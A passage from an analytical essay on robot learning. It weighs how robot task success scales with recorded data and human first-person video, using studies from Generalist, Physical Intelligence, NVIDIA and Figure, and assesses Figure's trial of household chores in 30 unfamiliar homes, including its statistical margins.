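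Better use of the same recordings can partly substitute for more data. People perform the same movement at different speeds, which gives the model conflicting examples. Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings so that similar situations had similar speeds, but kept differences in route, since going round an object on the left or the right can be equally good. The resulting model, GO-1-Pro, raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as training with 2.5 times the pretraining data would have. Several of the researchers work for AgiBot, which has an interest in showing that its data are useful, but the study passed peer review and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2026.

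Success rates have not yet levelled off in larger experiments. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on real robots was still rising when pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the success rate on one robot was 17.1% after 300 hours, 22.6% after 1,200, 27.3% after 5,000 and 44.1% after 30,000. The last step brought the largest gain, but it also used six times as much data. If the failure rate kept falling as it did in that step, halving it would take about 110 times as much data, or more than three million hours. The robots failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, regardless of the amount of data, so some skills may need something other than more data.

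### Generalist's three models

Generalist has published results from the largest collection of physical recordings discussed here. When it announced GEN-0 in November 2025, it claimed that a model has to be large enough to benefit from scaling. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while models with six and seven billion kept getting better. Generalist also claimed that error on a new task falls along a power law as pretraining data grow, and it uses this relationship to predict how a clothes-handling model would do after a billion recorded movements. The formula has no minimum error, so the predicted error approaches zero as data grow.

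Both claims are about prediction error, which measures how far the movement the model predicts is from the one a person made in a recording. Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots in blind comparisons, and average success rose with pretraining. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

GEN-1, released in April 2026, needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist compared it on three tasks with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

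| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps. The jump to GEN-1 is harder to attribute to data, because Generalist's collection had only roughly doubled while the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. If the extra data alone had caused that drop, b would have to be above 5, several times the highest value in Lin and colleagues' study. The company had also increased computing power, changed its pretraining and post-training methods, added learning from the robot's own experience and improved how the model runs. Those changes probably account for most of the gain.

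Generalist showed GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row. If the company committed in advance to reporting that run, the 200 successes put the failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. If it picked the best of several runs, the 200 successes are weaker evidence. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach a 99% success rate on every task it has tried.

GEN-1.5 followed in August. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. With no training on the task, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, which it kept in its short-term memory. Success rose to 83% after ten gradient steps (small adjustments to the model's internal numbers) on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. Earlier robot models often needed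 tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a new task.

GEN-1.5's success rates are lower than GEN-1's, but the robot needs far less preparation, which matters if it is to take on a new chore every day. The announcement does not report how versions of GEN-1.5 with less pretraining did on the same ten tasks, so nobody can plot how learning from one demonstration changes with the amount of pretraining.

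Generalist ran all these tests itself, on tasks it chose. Its GEN-0 announcement mentioned thousands of "data collection devices and robots", but in April 2026 the company wrote that pretraining for both GEN-0 and GEN-1 used no robot data. The recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices as they worked. Generalist's results therefore support the claim that large amounts of recorded physical interaction help, but not the narrower claim that the recordings must come from robots.

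### From falling prediction error to finished tasks

Prediction error is popular because a computer can calculate it in minutes from existing recordings, while robot trials take people, rooms and weeks of work. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), for example, uses it to show that a model keeps improving up to 20,000 hours of data, and that the amount of data matters more than the size of the model. But buyers care about how many tasks a robot finishes, which does not always improve when prediction error falls.

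One reason is that prediction error averages over every moment of a recording. Most moments are easy, such as moving an empty gripper through the air, while a few, such as grasping the glass, decide whether the task succeeds. A model can improve at the easy moments and still miss the grasp. Another reason is that the camera images in a recording show the results of the demonstrator's movements, while on a real robot they show the results of the model's own. A small mistake by the model can therefore lead to a situation that appears in no demonstration, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. A model may also finish the task despite a large prediction error, for example by going round an obstacle on the right when the demonstrator went round on the left.

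A robot's success rate can also change much faster than its accuracy at each step. Suppose a task has 20 moments at which a mistake would ruin it. A robot that gets each one right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its attempts. At 99% it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. A modest improvement in prediction could therefore raise the success rate a lot, or barely at all if it came at moments that matter little to the outcome.

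Lin and colleagues measured both prediction error and real-world score for their pouring policies. When they added environments and objects together, the two measures ranked the policies in exactly the same order. When they added only objects, the rankings matched poorly, and at 16 objects prediction error got worse although the robot's performance did not. The measures also ranked two training methods in opposite order. Adjusting only a small part of the vision model gave a lower prediction error than adjusting all of it (0.0049 against 0.006), but the robot's score was also lower (0.72 against 0.90).

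Other researchers have also found that a model with lower prediction error can perform worse. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites the robomimic study, in which the version of a model with the lowest error on unseen recordings could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version. It also describes a community experiment in which this error rose during training while success in simulation improved. Prediction error is a better guide to success when it is measured only on the decisive parts of each demonstration.

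Generalist's GEN-0 curve is therefore reasonable evidence that robot skill grows with more data, but much weaker evidence of how fast. The company changed the amount of data and kept the model and training method the same. Prediction error and real-world score agree best under those conditions, and the company's robot tests showed the same trend. In Lin and colleagues' pouring experiment, however, b was 0.58 for the real-world score and 0.32 for prediction error, so a forecast based on prediction error would have been too pessimistic. On another task it could be too optimistic. Another problem is that the curve has no floor, even though a perfect robot would still have some prediction error because people never repeat a movement exactly.

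GEN-1.5 provides weaker evidence about the effect of data. Its prediction error fell for more than eight months, but Generalist also changed the model's architecture and algorithms during that time, so the decline was not due to data alone.

### What a plateau can mean

Robot skill sometimes levels off as demonstrations are added. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes. It succeeded 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 hours and 82% after 160. The team says this is because skilled operators rarely get into the kinds of trouble that a robot does, so their demonstrations do not show how to get out of it.

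The researchers then let the robot work and had a person take over whenever it went wrong. They added these corrections to the training data and repeated the process. Three rounds raised the success rate of a different version of the model from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. The robot needed physical data from different situations, so this plateau was not evidence that it needed a new kind of model. To collect that data, people had to wait for the robot to fail.

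Corrections may not overcome every plateau. They can fix failures that build up from small errors, but *What Matters* points out that when a scene is rearranged, policies that have memorised it go wrong from the start, before errors can accumulate.

The precision a task requires can also limit how much more data helps. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance. With 10 millimetres of clearance, b was 0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times the data. With 4 millimetres, b was 0.19, and halving the failures took about 38 times the data. The amount of data needed grew faster than exponentially as the clearance approached a limit, which the team estimated at 2.35 millimetres for its standard set-up.

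That limit depended on the equipment and the demonstrations. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 millimetres. Replacing cautious demonstrations, full of small corrections, with direct insertions lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The direct method failed about half the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to learn from. These results come from simulation, with one training run for each combination of clearance and data, so the exact limits may not hold on real robots. They do relate Goldberg's point about sub-millimetre errors to the amount of data a robot needs.

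A plateau can also come from a model that is too small. In another of the same team's tasks, rolling a ball to a target, success did not improve predictably with data until the researchers enlarged the network. The labelling method can matter too. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), more human video first helped and then hurt under one method but kept helping under another.

### Which curves would count for or against the forecast

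The robot-data forecast would gain most support if full-task failures kept falling from 10% to below 1% as developers added varied recordings and changed nothing else. Under the new-architecture forecast, failures would level off well above 1%. The result would be stronger if it held for tasks and places absent from training, because Sartor and Thompson found the slowest gains there. None of the curves described above covers this range with only the data changing.

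A plateau would count against the forecast only after its supporters had tried to fix it with new environments, corrections, better sensors and a larger model. If the failure rate still stayed at 5%, and then fell when a model of the same size learned to predict the results of its actions from the same recordings, that would be strong evidence for the new-architecture forecast.

Even if failures keep falling as data grows, a slow enough decline could also count against the robot-data forecast. If b stays near 0.1 on new tasks, halving the failures takes about a thousand times as much data. More recordings would still help in principle, but developers would have strong reason to look for a substitute in simulation or general training.

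The general-model forecast is that robots will fail less often at every amount of demonstration data as the underlying model grows, so they will need few demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports a result of this kind. With five demonstrations per task, enlarging the general-purpose model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised success on one part of LIBERO from 39.4% to 77.4%. Twenty-five demonstrations per task were almost enough to reach the maximum score on that part, while the longer tasks continued to benefit from more. Since policies can pass LIBERO by memorising scenes, the same comparison on real robots in unfamiliar rooms would be much more convincing. A similar result there would count against the view that robots need enormous physical datasets.

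Testing very reliable robots takes many trials. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without failing. An evaluator needs roughly 2,300 trials of each policy to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence.

A developer could run a smaller test by pretraining the same large model on 50,000 and then on 500,000 hours of equally varied recordings, adding one hour of data for each task, and letting outsiders choose the tasks and count the failures. If the failure rate had no floor and was 10% with the smaller dataset, the larger one would reduce it to about 3% if b were 0.5, but only to about 8% if b were 0.1. The first result would favour the robot-data forecast, and the second would suggest that recordings alone improve robot skill too slowly. Generalist already has enough recordings to run this test.

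## Whether recordings of people can stand in for robot data

People could quickly supply half a million hours of physical recordings, far more than any public collection of robot data holds. Fifty people took a year to record the 350 hours of robot demonstrations in DROID, a public dataset. Egocentric-100K, a collection of first-person video, holds about 100,000 hours from 14,228 workers who wore cameras on the job. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists both datasets and puts the entire public supply of robot data at about 20,000 hours.

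The robot-data forecast therefore has a fast version and a slow one. In the fast version, recordings of people can replace most robot data, so developers can get almost as many hours of recordings as they are willing to pay for. In the slow version, models can learn the hardest parts of a task only from robot data, so progress depends on how many robots and operators a company has, or on how soon its robots can do paid work that produces data.

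Recording a person doing a task is faster than teleoperating a robot through the same task. In *Duet* (2026), a successful demonstration took 228 seconds on average by teleoperation and 42 seconds by hand. The gap tends to widen with difficulty. *RoboPaint* (2026) reports that teleoperation took 2.6 times as long for moving an object and up to 5.3 times as long for chores such as folding clothes. Teleoperation can also require two people. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) counts both and reports 38 demonstrations per person-hour by teleoperation and 214 by filming someone.

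A bigger advantage is that people can record at home or at work without a robot. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, runs an app called Index that pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people in 108 countries have downloaded the app, and they upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years a day. At that rate, Index would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 56 years, compared with 1,700 years at Generalist's 2025 pace. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would cut the time to about seven months.

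Much of this video may be unusable. Figure removes poor footage, fraudulent uploads and near-duplicates, but does not say how much is left. For *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept about 1,850 of about 18,000 hours of raw first-person video from several sources. If Figure also kept a tenth, Index would still grow three times as fast as Generalist's collection did in late 2025.

### From first-person video to robot movement

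Video contains no motor commands, so developers have to extract movements from it. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, most of whom work at Physical Intelligence, describe a fairly simple way to do this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

A person wears a phone on the head and a small camera on each wrist, and repeats a task while keeping both hands in view. Software works out how the phone moved through the room, then locates 17 points on each hand in three dimensions. It uses the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate a single position and orientation, which stands in for the robot's gripper. The model learns to predict changes in that position and orientation. The phone's path stands in for the movement of the robot's wheeled base.

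In joint training, half the examples come from people and half from robots doing the most similar task available. The model learns from both in the same way, by predicting the next movement and naming the next step, such as picking up a bottle. But it learns when to open and close the gripper only from robot data, because the team found it too hard to estimate from video how open a hand was.

Robots with fingers need more detail. In *EgoScale*, a study led by NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tracked 21 points on each human hand. They then calculated the joint angles that would put a robot hand with 22 movable joints in the closest matching pose, a step called retargeting. Robots trained on wrist movement alone often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too early.

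Each step loses information. The hand tracker that Kareer and colleagues used misplaced joints by 25 to 49 millimetres on average. Even after correcting for the position, orientation and size of the whole hand, the error was 6 to 9 millimetres, while success with Goldberg's glass of water can depend on less than a millimetre. Video also does not record force or touch, so a firm grip and a gentle one can look the same, and there is no record of how heavy an object feels or when it starts to slip.

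### Physical Intelligence's study

Kareer and colleagues examined whether a robot could learn something that only the human recordings contained. For each of four tests, they filmed three to five hours of video and added it to the training data for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA. In each case, robot data on a similar task already existed.

| Test | What only the human video contained | Without human video | With human video |
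|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The kitchen tools on it | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the overall gain as roughly twofold, but the average of the four scores rises from 42% to 66%, a factor of 1.6. The table-clearing and egg scores include partial credit. Each result comes from only 20 to 40 trials, so the gain on table clearing could be partly chance.

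The team then repeated the tests with models pretrained on different shares of the scene and task combinations in the company's robot data. Human video did not help models pretrained on none or a quarter of the combinations. It clearly helped those pretrained on three quarters or all of them, and it helped more when the team added data from other types of robot. On egg sorting, more robot pretraining soon stopped improving models trained without human video, but it kept increasing the benefit of the video.

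This supports Levine's view that robot experience should come first and video second. It counts against skipping robot data, because the human video did not help the models that had the least robot data. The recordings were also close to ideal, since people performed the tested tasks repeatedly for the camera and reviewers rejected about a tenth of the results. Video of people going about their day would be harder to learn from.

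The team also compared human video with demonstrations on the robot it was testing. On the egg and dresser tasks, the two were almost equally useful. On the table-clearing task, the score was 25% with human video and 65% with data from the target robot. Data from a different model of robot arm also helped on this task, but less than data from the target robot. Human video may therefore be about as useful for training as data from an unfamiliar robot.

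### NVIDIA's EgoScale

Zheng and colleagues pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and other places, thousands of times as much video as Physical Intelligence had for each task. Jim Fan, who argued for simulation in 2025, was one of the project's leaders.

The team compared versions trained on about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. It measured how far each version's predictions were from people's actual wrist and hand movements in new videos, and fitted this formula:

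error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

This is a log-linear relationship, in which each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount. The paper gives D in hours, but the errors come out positive only if D is in thousands of hours. In those units, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or about 0.002 per doubling. The fitted line accounts for 99.83% of the variation among the five errors (R² = 0.9983).

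The line cannot continue indefinitely, because it reaches zero at about three million hours. Index users could upload that much video in ten weeks. Zheng and colleagues do not extend the line beyond the range they measured.

Robots' average score on five difficult tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe, also rose with more human video, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. Each version was tested after further training on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task. The scores include partial credit, and the R² of 0.9983 describes errors on human video, not these scores. Zheng and colleagues argue that error on human video is a good guide to robot performance because the two improved together. But any two measures that improve with data will be strongly correlated across five models, so this is modest evidence that the same error would predict success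 for another robot or training method.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) has more direct evidence. Its developers kept the robot and simulation data fixed and increased the human recordings in four steps, from none to 7,831 hours. Full-task success on four real-robot tasks rose at every step.

EgoScale's video helped without any earlier robot pretraining. This doesn't contradict Physical Intelligence's results, because Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something absent from its own data. EgoScale's robots received demonstrations of the exact task after the video training, so the experiment shows that human video makes robot demonstrations more useful, not that it can replace them.

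Zheng and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They also added a middle stage of training with about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded on similar tasks with matching cameras. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Models trained without the large-scale video or without the middle stage failed. A few hours of robot data may therefore be enough for some skills, which would favour the fast version of the robot-data forecast.

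### Figure's curve for Index

Figure's curve is more relevant to the forecasts than EgoScale's because Figure measured error on a robot's movements instead of a person's. The company pretrained four models of the same size on samples of Index, each twice as large as the one before and including it, then gave all four the same later training. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling.

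Figure also predicted the error of the largest run before starting it. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that the prediction used the three smaller runs and missed by 0.54% of the total change in error. An accurate advance prediction is better evidence than a line fitted to finished results.

However, Figure's prediction extended only one doubling beyond the data used to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error starts at 100 and falls by a tenth with each doubling, giving 100, 90, 81 and 72.9. A curve that levels off at 5 could give 100, 90, 81.05 and 73.05. The final errors differ by about 0.54% of the total drop, so a prediction as accurate as Figure's could not show whether the curve had a floor. The two curves would stay close for several more doublings, although only the first could eventually fall below 5.

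Four points spanning an eightfold range also cannot rule out a sudden change just beyond that range. The clothes-folding robot that Xu, Li and colleagues trained improved rapidly before levelling off, and anyone who had seen only the first part of its curve would have expected much more improvement.

Figure did not vary the model's size in this experiment, so the curve does not show how much a larger model would gain. It also does not show how many more tasks the robot would finish. In a separate trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure compared success with and without Index pretraining, but two points are not enough to predict how success will change as Index grows.

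### What an hour of human video is worth

Small experiments give very different estimates of how much human data is worth relative to robot data. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), 200 human demonstrations gave a score of 53% on two tasks, closing a laptop and pulling a curtain, while 50 robot demonstrations gave 63% and 57%. By this measure, a human demonstration was worth less than a quarter of a robot one, although on the curtain task the human data still took 27% less labour to collect.

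*HumanEgo* (2026) found the opposite on a bread-serving task. Its team kept the total recording time at 30 minutes and varied how much of it came from people. Success rose from 65% with only robot data to 95% with only human data.

Ma and colleagues made a much larger comparison, between 5,000 hours of human video and 5,000 hours of robot data. They pretrained the same type of model on each, then gave both models the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On 25 tasks absent from those demonstrations, prediction error kept falling as they added human video, but adding robot data soon stopped helping.

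The comparison matched the human video and robot data by hours but not by variety. Ma and colleagues chose the human video for its range of objects, skills and places, whereas much of the robot data came from fixed workstations and scripted tasks. Robot data from equally varied places might have done as well. Variety matters for human recordings too. When Yuan and colleagues took all their human video from one source, the error in predicting the robot's wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as when they took a similar amount from several sources.

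### Whether video can teach touch

The main objection to the fast version, made by Brooks, is that a robot cannot learn touch from recordings that do not contain it. Some of the results above support him. Kareer and colleagues sorted failures into reasoning errors, such as putting an object in the wrong place, and dexterity errors, such as missing a grasp. With human video, reasoning errors in the spice test fell from 39% of trials to 6%, but dexterity errors only from 29% to 23%. On the dresser, dexterity errors rose from 12% to 26%, probably because more attempts got far enough for the robot to fumble. In egg packing, however, human video led to far fewer dexterity errors.

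Yuan and colleagues found a similar divide when they kept robot data fixed and increased human video a hundredfold. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently fall. In a simulated kitchen, a VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and a world action model's rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials per model, chance alone could explain either gain.

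Figure's own products also suggest that touch matters. The company says in *Introducing Helix 02* that touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms let it pick out single pills and dispense exact amounts from a syringe.

A supporter of the fast version could note that EgoScale's robots, guided only by cameras, handled a syringe, a deck of cards and bottle caps. Its human recordings contained no force measurements, but adding more recordings still improved scores on these tasks. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that video cannot help with contact tasks. However, the video may have taught the approach and the order of movements, while the robot demonstrations that followed taught the grip.

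Video alone seems to be enough when a task doesn't involve handling objects. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that robots learned to walk through cluttered homes to a named place, such as the fridge, using only first-person human video.

Developers can also record touch along with video. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two-handed robots on human demonstrations that include both. If this works widely, the missing information would be a limitation of today's recordings rather than of learning from people. But the large collections of ordinary video would then be less useful, because they don't record touch.

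### What each forecast expects from ten times as much

EgoScale's average robot score rose by 0.41 when human video grew twentyfold. At the same pace, another tenfold increase would take it from 0.71 to just above 1, which is impossible because 1 is a perfect score. The curve must therefore flatten, and the forecasts disagree about when and why. These expectations follow from each camp's broader position:

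| Forecast | What happens if human video grows tenfold and robot data stay the same | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General-model | Robots improve, but general-purpose models improve about as much without recordings made for robots | Large gains that general-purpose models cannot match without such recordings |
| Robot-data, fast version | Full-task success keeps rising, even on tasks that need careful force | Success stalls until robot data grow too |
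| Robot-data, slow version | Robots make fewer reasoning errors but still fumble | Dexterity errors keep falling without more robot data |
| Simulation | Robots choose better actions, but simulated practice does more to reduce fumbling | Extra video reduces fumbling as much as simulated practice does |
| New-architecture | Models that learn to predict what happens in the video keep improving, while models that only copy movements level off | Both kinds of model improve equally |

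Some developers have gone well beyond a tenfold increase. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a project called Dyna-2 pretrained on a million hours of human video, almost 50 times as much as EgoScale. Its predictions of robot movements improved with scale on robot data absent from training, and its robots performed better after further training on their tasks. All five positions in the table are consistent with these results. To distinguish between them, Dyna-2's developers would need to keep the robot data fixed and report reasoning errors and dexterity errors separately, because a drop in either could raise the success rate.

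## Trials in homes the robot has never seen

More recordings are worth paying for only if they help a robot do its job, and a household robot has to work in homes it has never seen. If it needs new training in each one, someone must record demonstrations in the customer's kitchen for every sale. Developers therefore test robots in homes that contributed nothing to the training data. The best of these trials count finished chores instead of measuring prediction error.

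### What a trial holds back

A trial can use a home, objects, a task or a robot that was not in the training data. A new home changes the height of the bed, the gap between the bed and the wall, the floor and the light. A mobile robot also has to find somewhere to stand before it can reach for anything. New objects may be new versions of a familiar kind, such as a thicker towel, or a kind missing from the training data. A new task is one that nobody has demonstrated to the model. A new robot has different joints, cameras or hands from the robots that produced the training data.

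Success at a trained chore in a new home is consistent with all four forecasts, so it does little to separate them. The general-model forecast includes a riskier prediction, that a robot will need little or no training of its own even when the task or the robot is new. Some developers with other approaches also want to reduce training this much. *RDT2* describes a model that learned from more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with a hand-held device. Its developers want it to follow instructions and control different robots without new training for every new situation.

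### How many homes π0.5 learned from

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) measures how a robot's performance in an unfamiliar home depends on the number of homes in its training data. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. It also had data from fixed arms in many other homes, from laboratory robots, and from images and text on the web.

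The team trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained for the same number of steps, chosen so that each would learn from the same number of different examples. Any gain therefore came from the variety of places, not the volume of data. The team then tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. The average score generally rose with the number of training locations.

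The team gave another model the same broad training plus data from the test rooms. The model trained on 104 other locations did about as well on these chores without that data. Two more models skipped the broad pretraining, and both did much worse, even though one had trained on data from the test rooms.

These scores include partial credit. Making a bed was worth five points: one for the blanket, one for each of two pillows, and two for neatness. A robot that straightened the blanket and placed one pillow would score 40% and leave the bed half made. The team also excluded trials it had cancelled because of robot faults or lack of time.

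The company also tested π0.5 in three real homes, where its scores were similar to those in the mock rooms. Some of its mistakes involved features of the home, such as unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that were hard for the robot to open. Others could have happened anywhere. The robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

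Another experiment bears on where the skill came from. The robots had to move a named object to the right place, and the team left out one source of training data at a time:

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

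The two columns come from different sets of objects, so the higher score for unfamiliar kinds does not mean they were easier in general. Web data helped only with unfamiliar kinds, probably because it taught the model what the words referred to. Data from other robots helped more, and with both kinds, which favours the robot-data forecast. But the table understates the value of general training, because every version started from a vision-language model already trained on web data.

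Physical Intelligence's later work tests robots on new tasks as well as in new homes. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a 2026 model that follows open-ended instructions in unseen kitchens and bedrooms with no task-specific training. The model also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which required combining skills in a new way, while a person coached it through the steps in words. The team then used the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, and the robot did the task by itself. The first success was therefore zero-shot for the movements but not for the plan, which came from the coach.

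π0.7 does less than π0.5 to separate the forecasts, even though it is more capable, because it mixes more of the four routes. It starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters, learns from demonstrations, failed attempts and human video, and can use a world model's images of the next step.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published a much larger trial of whether a robot could finish chores. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid, controlled by a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), described work in unseen places as the "holy grail for robotics". Earlier versions of Helix could unload dishwashers and tidy rooms, but Figure had trained them on data from the places where they would work (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose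 humanoid robots*).

The homes and objects in the trial were held out from training, but the chores and the robot were the same. According to 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding in advance. An AI model compared them with the task-specific data, and people checked its work. The robot used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home contained. Figure had already collected data on all three chores in other places, and used that data to turn one pretrained model into three policies, one for each chore. It used the same three policies in all 30 homes.

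The check for overlap covered the task-specific data, but Index, Figure's huge collection of human recordings, almost certainly contains similar towels and toys. 腾讯科技 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for pretraining. Contributors were uploading 35 minutes of video every second in September, so 1.9% of one day's uploads would be more than 900 hours. The model may therefore have learned from many recordings of people making beds, which is the purpose of training on human video.

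To succeed in Figure's trials, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, or fold four towels and put them in a basket. To make a bed, it had to place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. It had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

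Figure ran 140 trials of each chore, and another 140 with a policy that had no Index pretraining:

| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Tidying the living room | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| All 420 trials | 237 (56%) | 35 (8%) |

Figure's own text gives 9% for the policy without Index, but 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%.

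The number of steps in a chore strongly affects these percentages. If a robot is equally likely to make a mistake with each of 14 toys and tidies the whole room 40% of the time, it handles each toy correctly about 94% of the time. Without Index pretraining, it handles each toy correctly about 81% of the time. The pretraining could therefore have raised full-task success eightfold by preventing two thirds of the mistakes with individual toys. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel, so the robot may have been more reliable with a toy than with a towel even though tidying had the lowest score.

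The two policies had the same architecture, task-specific data and training settings, and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in unfamiliar homes. It also measured finished chores, while Figure's Index curve measured only prediction error.

However, the policy without Index was a weak baseline. It started from random weights and learned only from the task-specific data, so it had both less training and less variety. The trial shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than pretraining on robot data, simulated practice, or general text and images.

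Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index alone, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. A robot can evidently do housework in new homes without one, which is evidence against the view that general training has to come first. General training could still have a large benefit. To measure it, Figure would need to test two more policies that start from a vision-language model, one pretrained on Index and one not.

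Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had learned the same task from data collected where the robot would work. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often with half as much task-specific data. The comparison is not matched, because the two models were also initialized differently, but it agrees with Physical Intelligence's result for π0.5. In both cases, a robot in an unfamiliar place did about as well as one whose training included that place. Many of Helix 2.5's 183 failures may therefore have been due to the difficulty of the chores and would have happened in a familiar home too.

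### How precise the 56% is

If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.564 and n = 420, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the range is about 52% to 61%.

Trials in the same home are not fully independent, because they share furniture, floors and light. If a toy rolls under a low sofa in one trial, another toy may do the same in the next. The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With m trials per home, the margin of error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the trials were independent.

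Figure's 420 trials average 14 per home. If ρ is 0.1, the factor is √2.3, or about 1.5, and the margin becomes 7.2 points. The range is then 49% to 64%, and the 420 trials provide only as much information as 183 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and it would mean that most homes have success rates within about 16 points of the average, between 40% and 72%. If ρ were 0.3, the margin would be about 10 points.

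When homes differ this much, adding homes reduces the margin of error more than adding trials in the same homes. With ρ at 0.1, even unlimited trials in Figure's 30 homes would leave a margin of 5.6 points. Under the same conditions, three homes, the number in π0.5's real-home test, would leave a margin of about 18 points for a robot that succeeds half the time. The number of homes is therefore the main strength of Figure's trial.

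The effect of Index is far too large to be chance. The two policies' success rates differ by 48 points, with a margin of error of about 8 if ρ is 0.1. The differences between chores are less certain, since each chore has only 140 trials and a margin of 9 or 10 points. Tidying clearly succeeded less often than the other two, but the five-point gap between beds and towels could easily be chance.

None of these margins accounts for how the homes were chosen. 极客公园's reporter thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) similarly suggests that they may have lacked things like Lego on the carpet, charging cables between sofa cushions and piles of toys that block the way. A robot could succeed 56% of the time in tidy rentals and much less often in homes where people live. Figure's staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without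 fixed starting positions, but this added only the kinds of mess they thought of.

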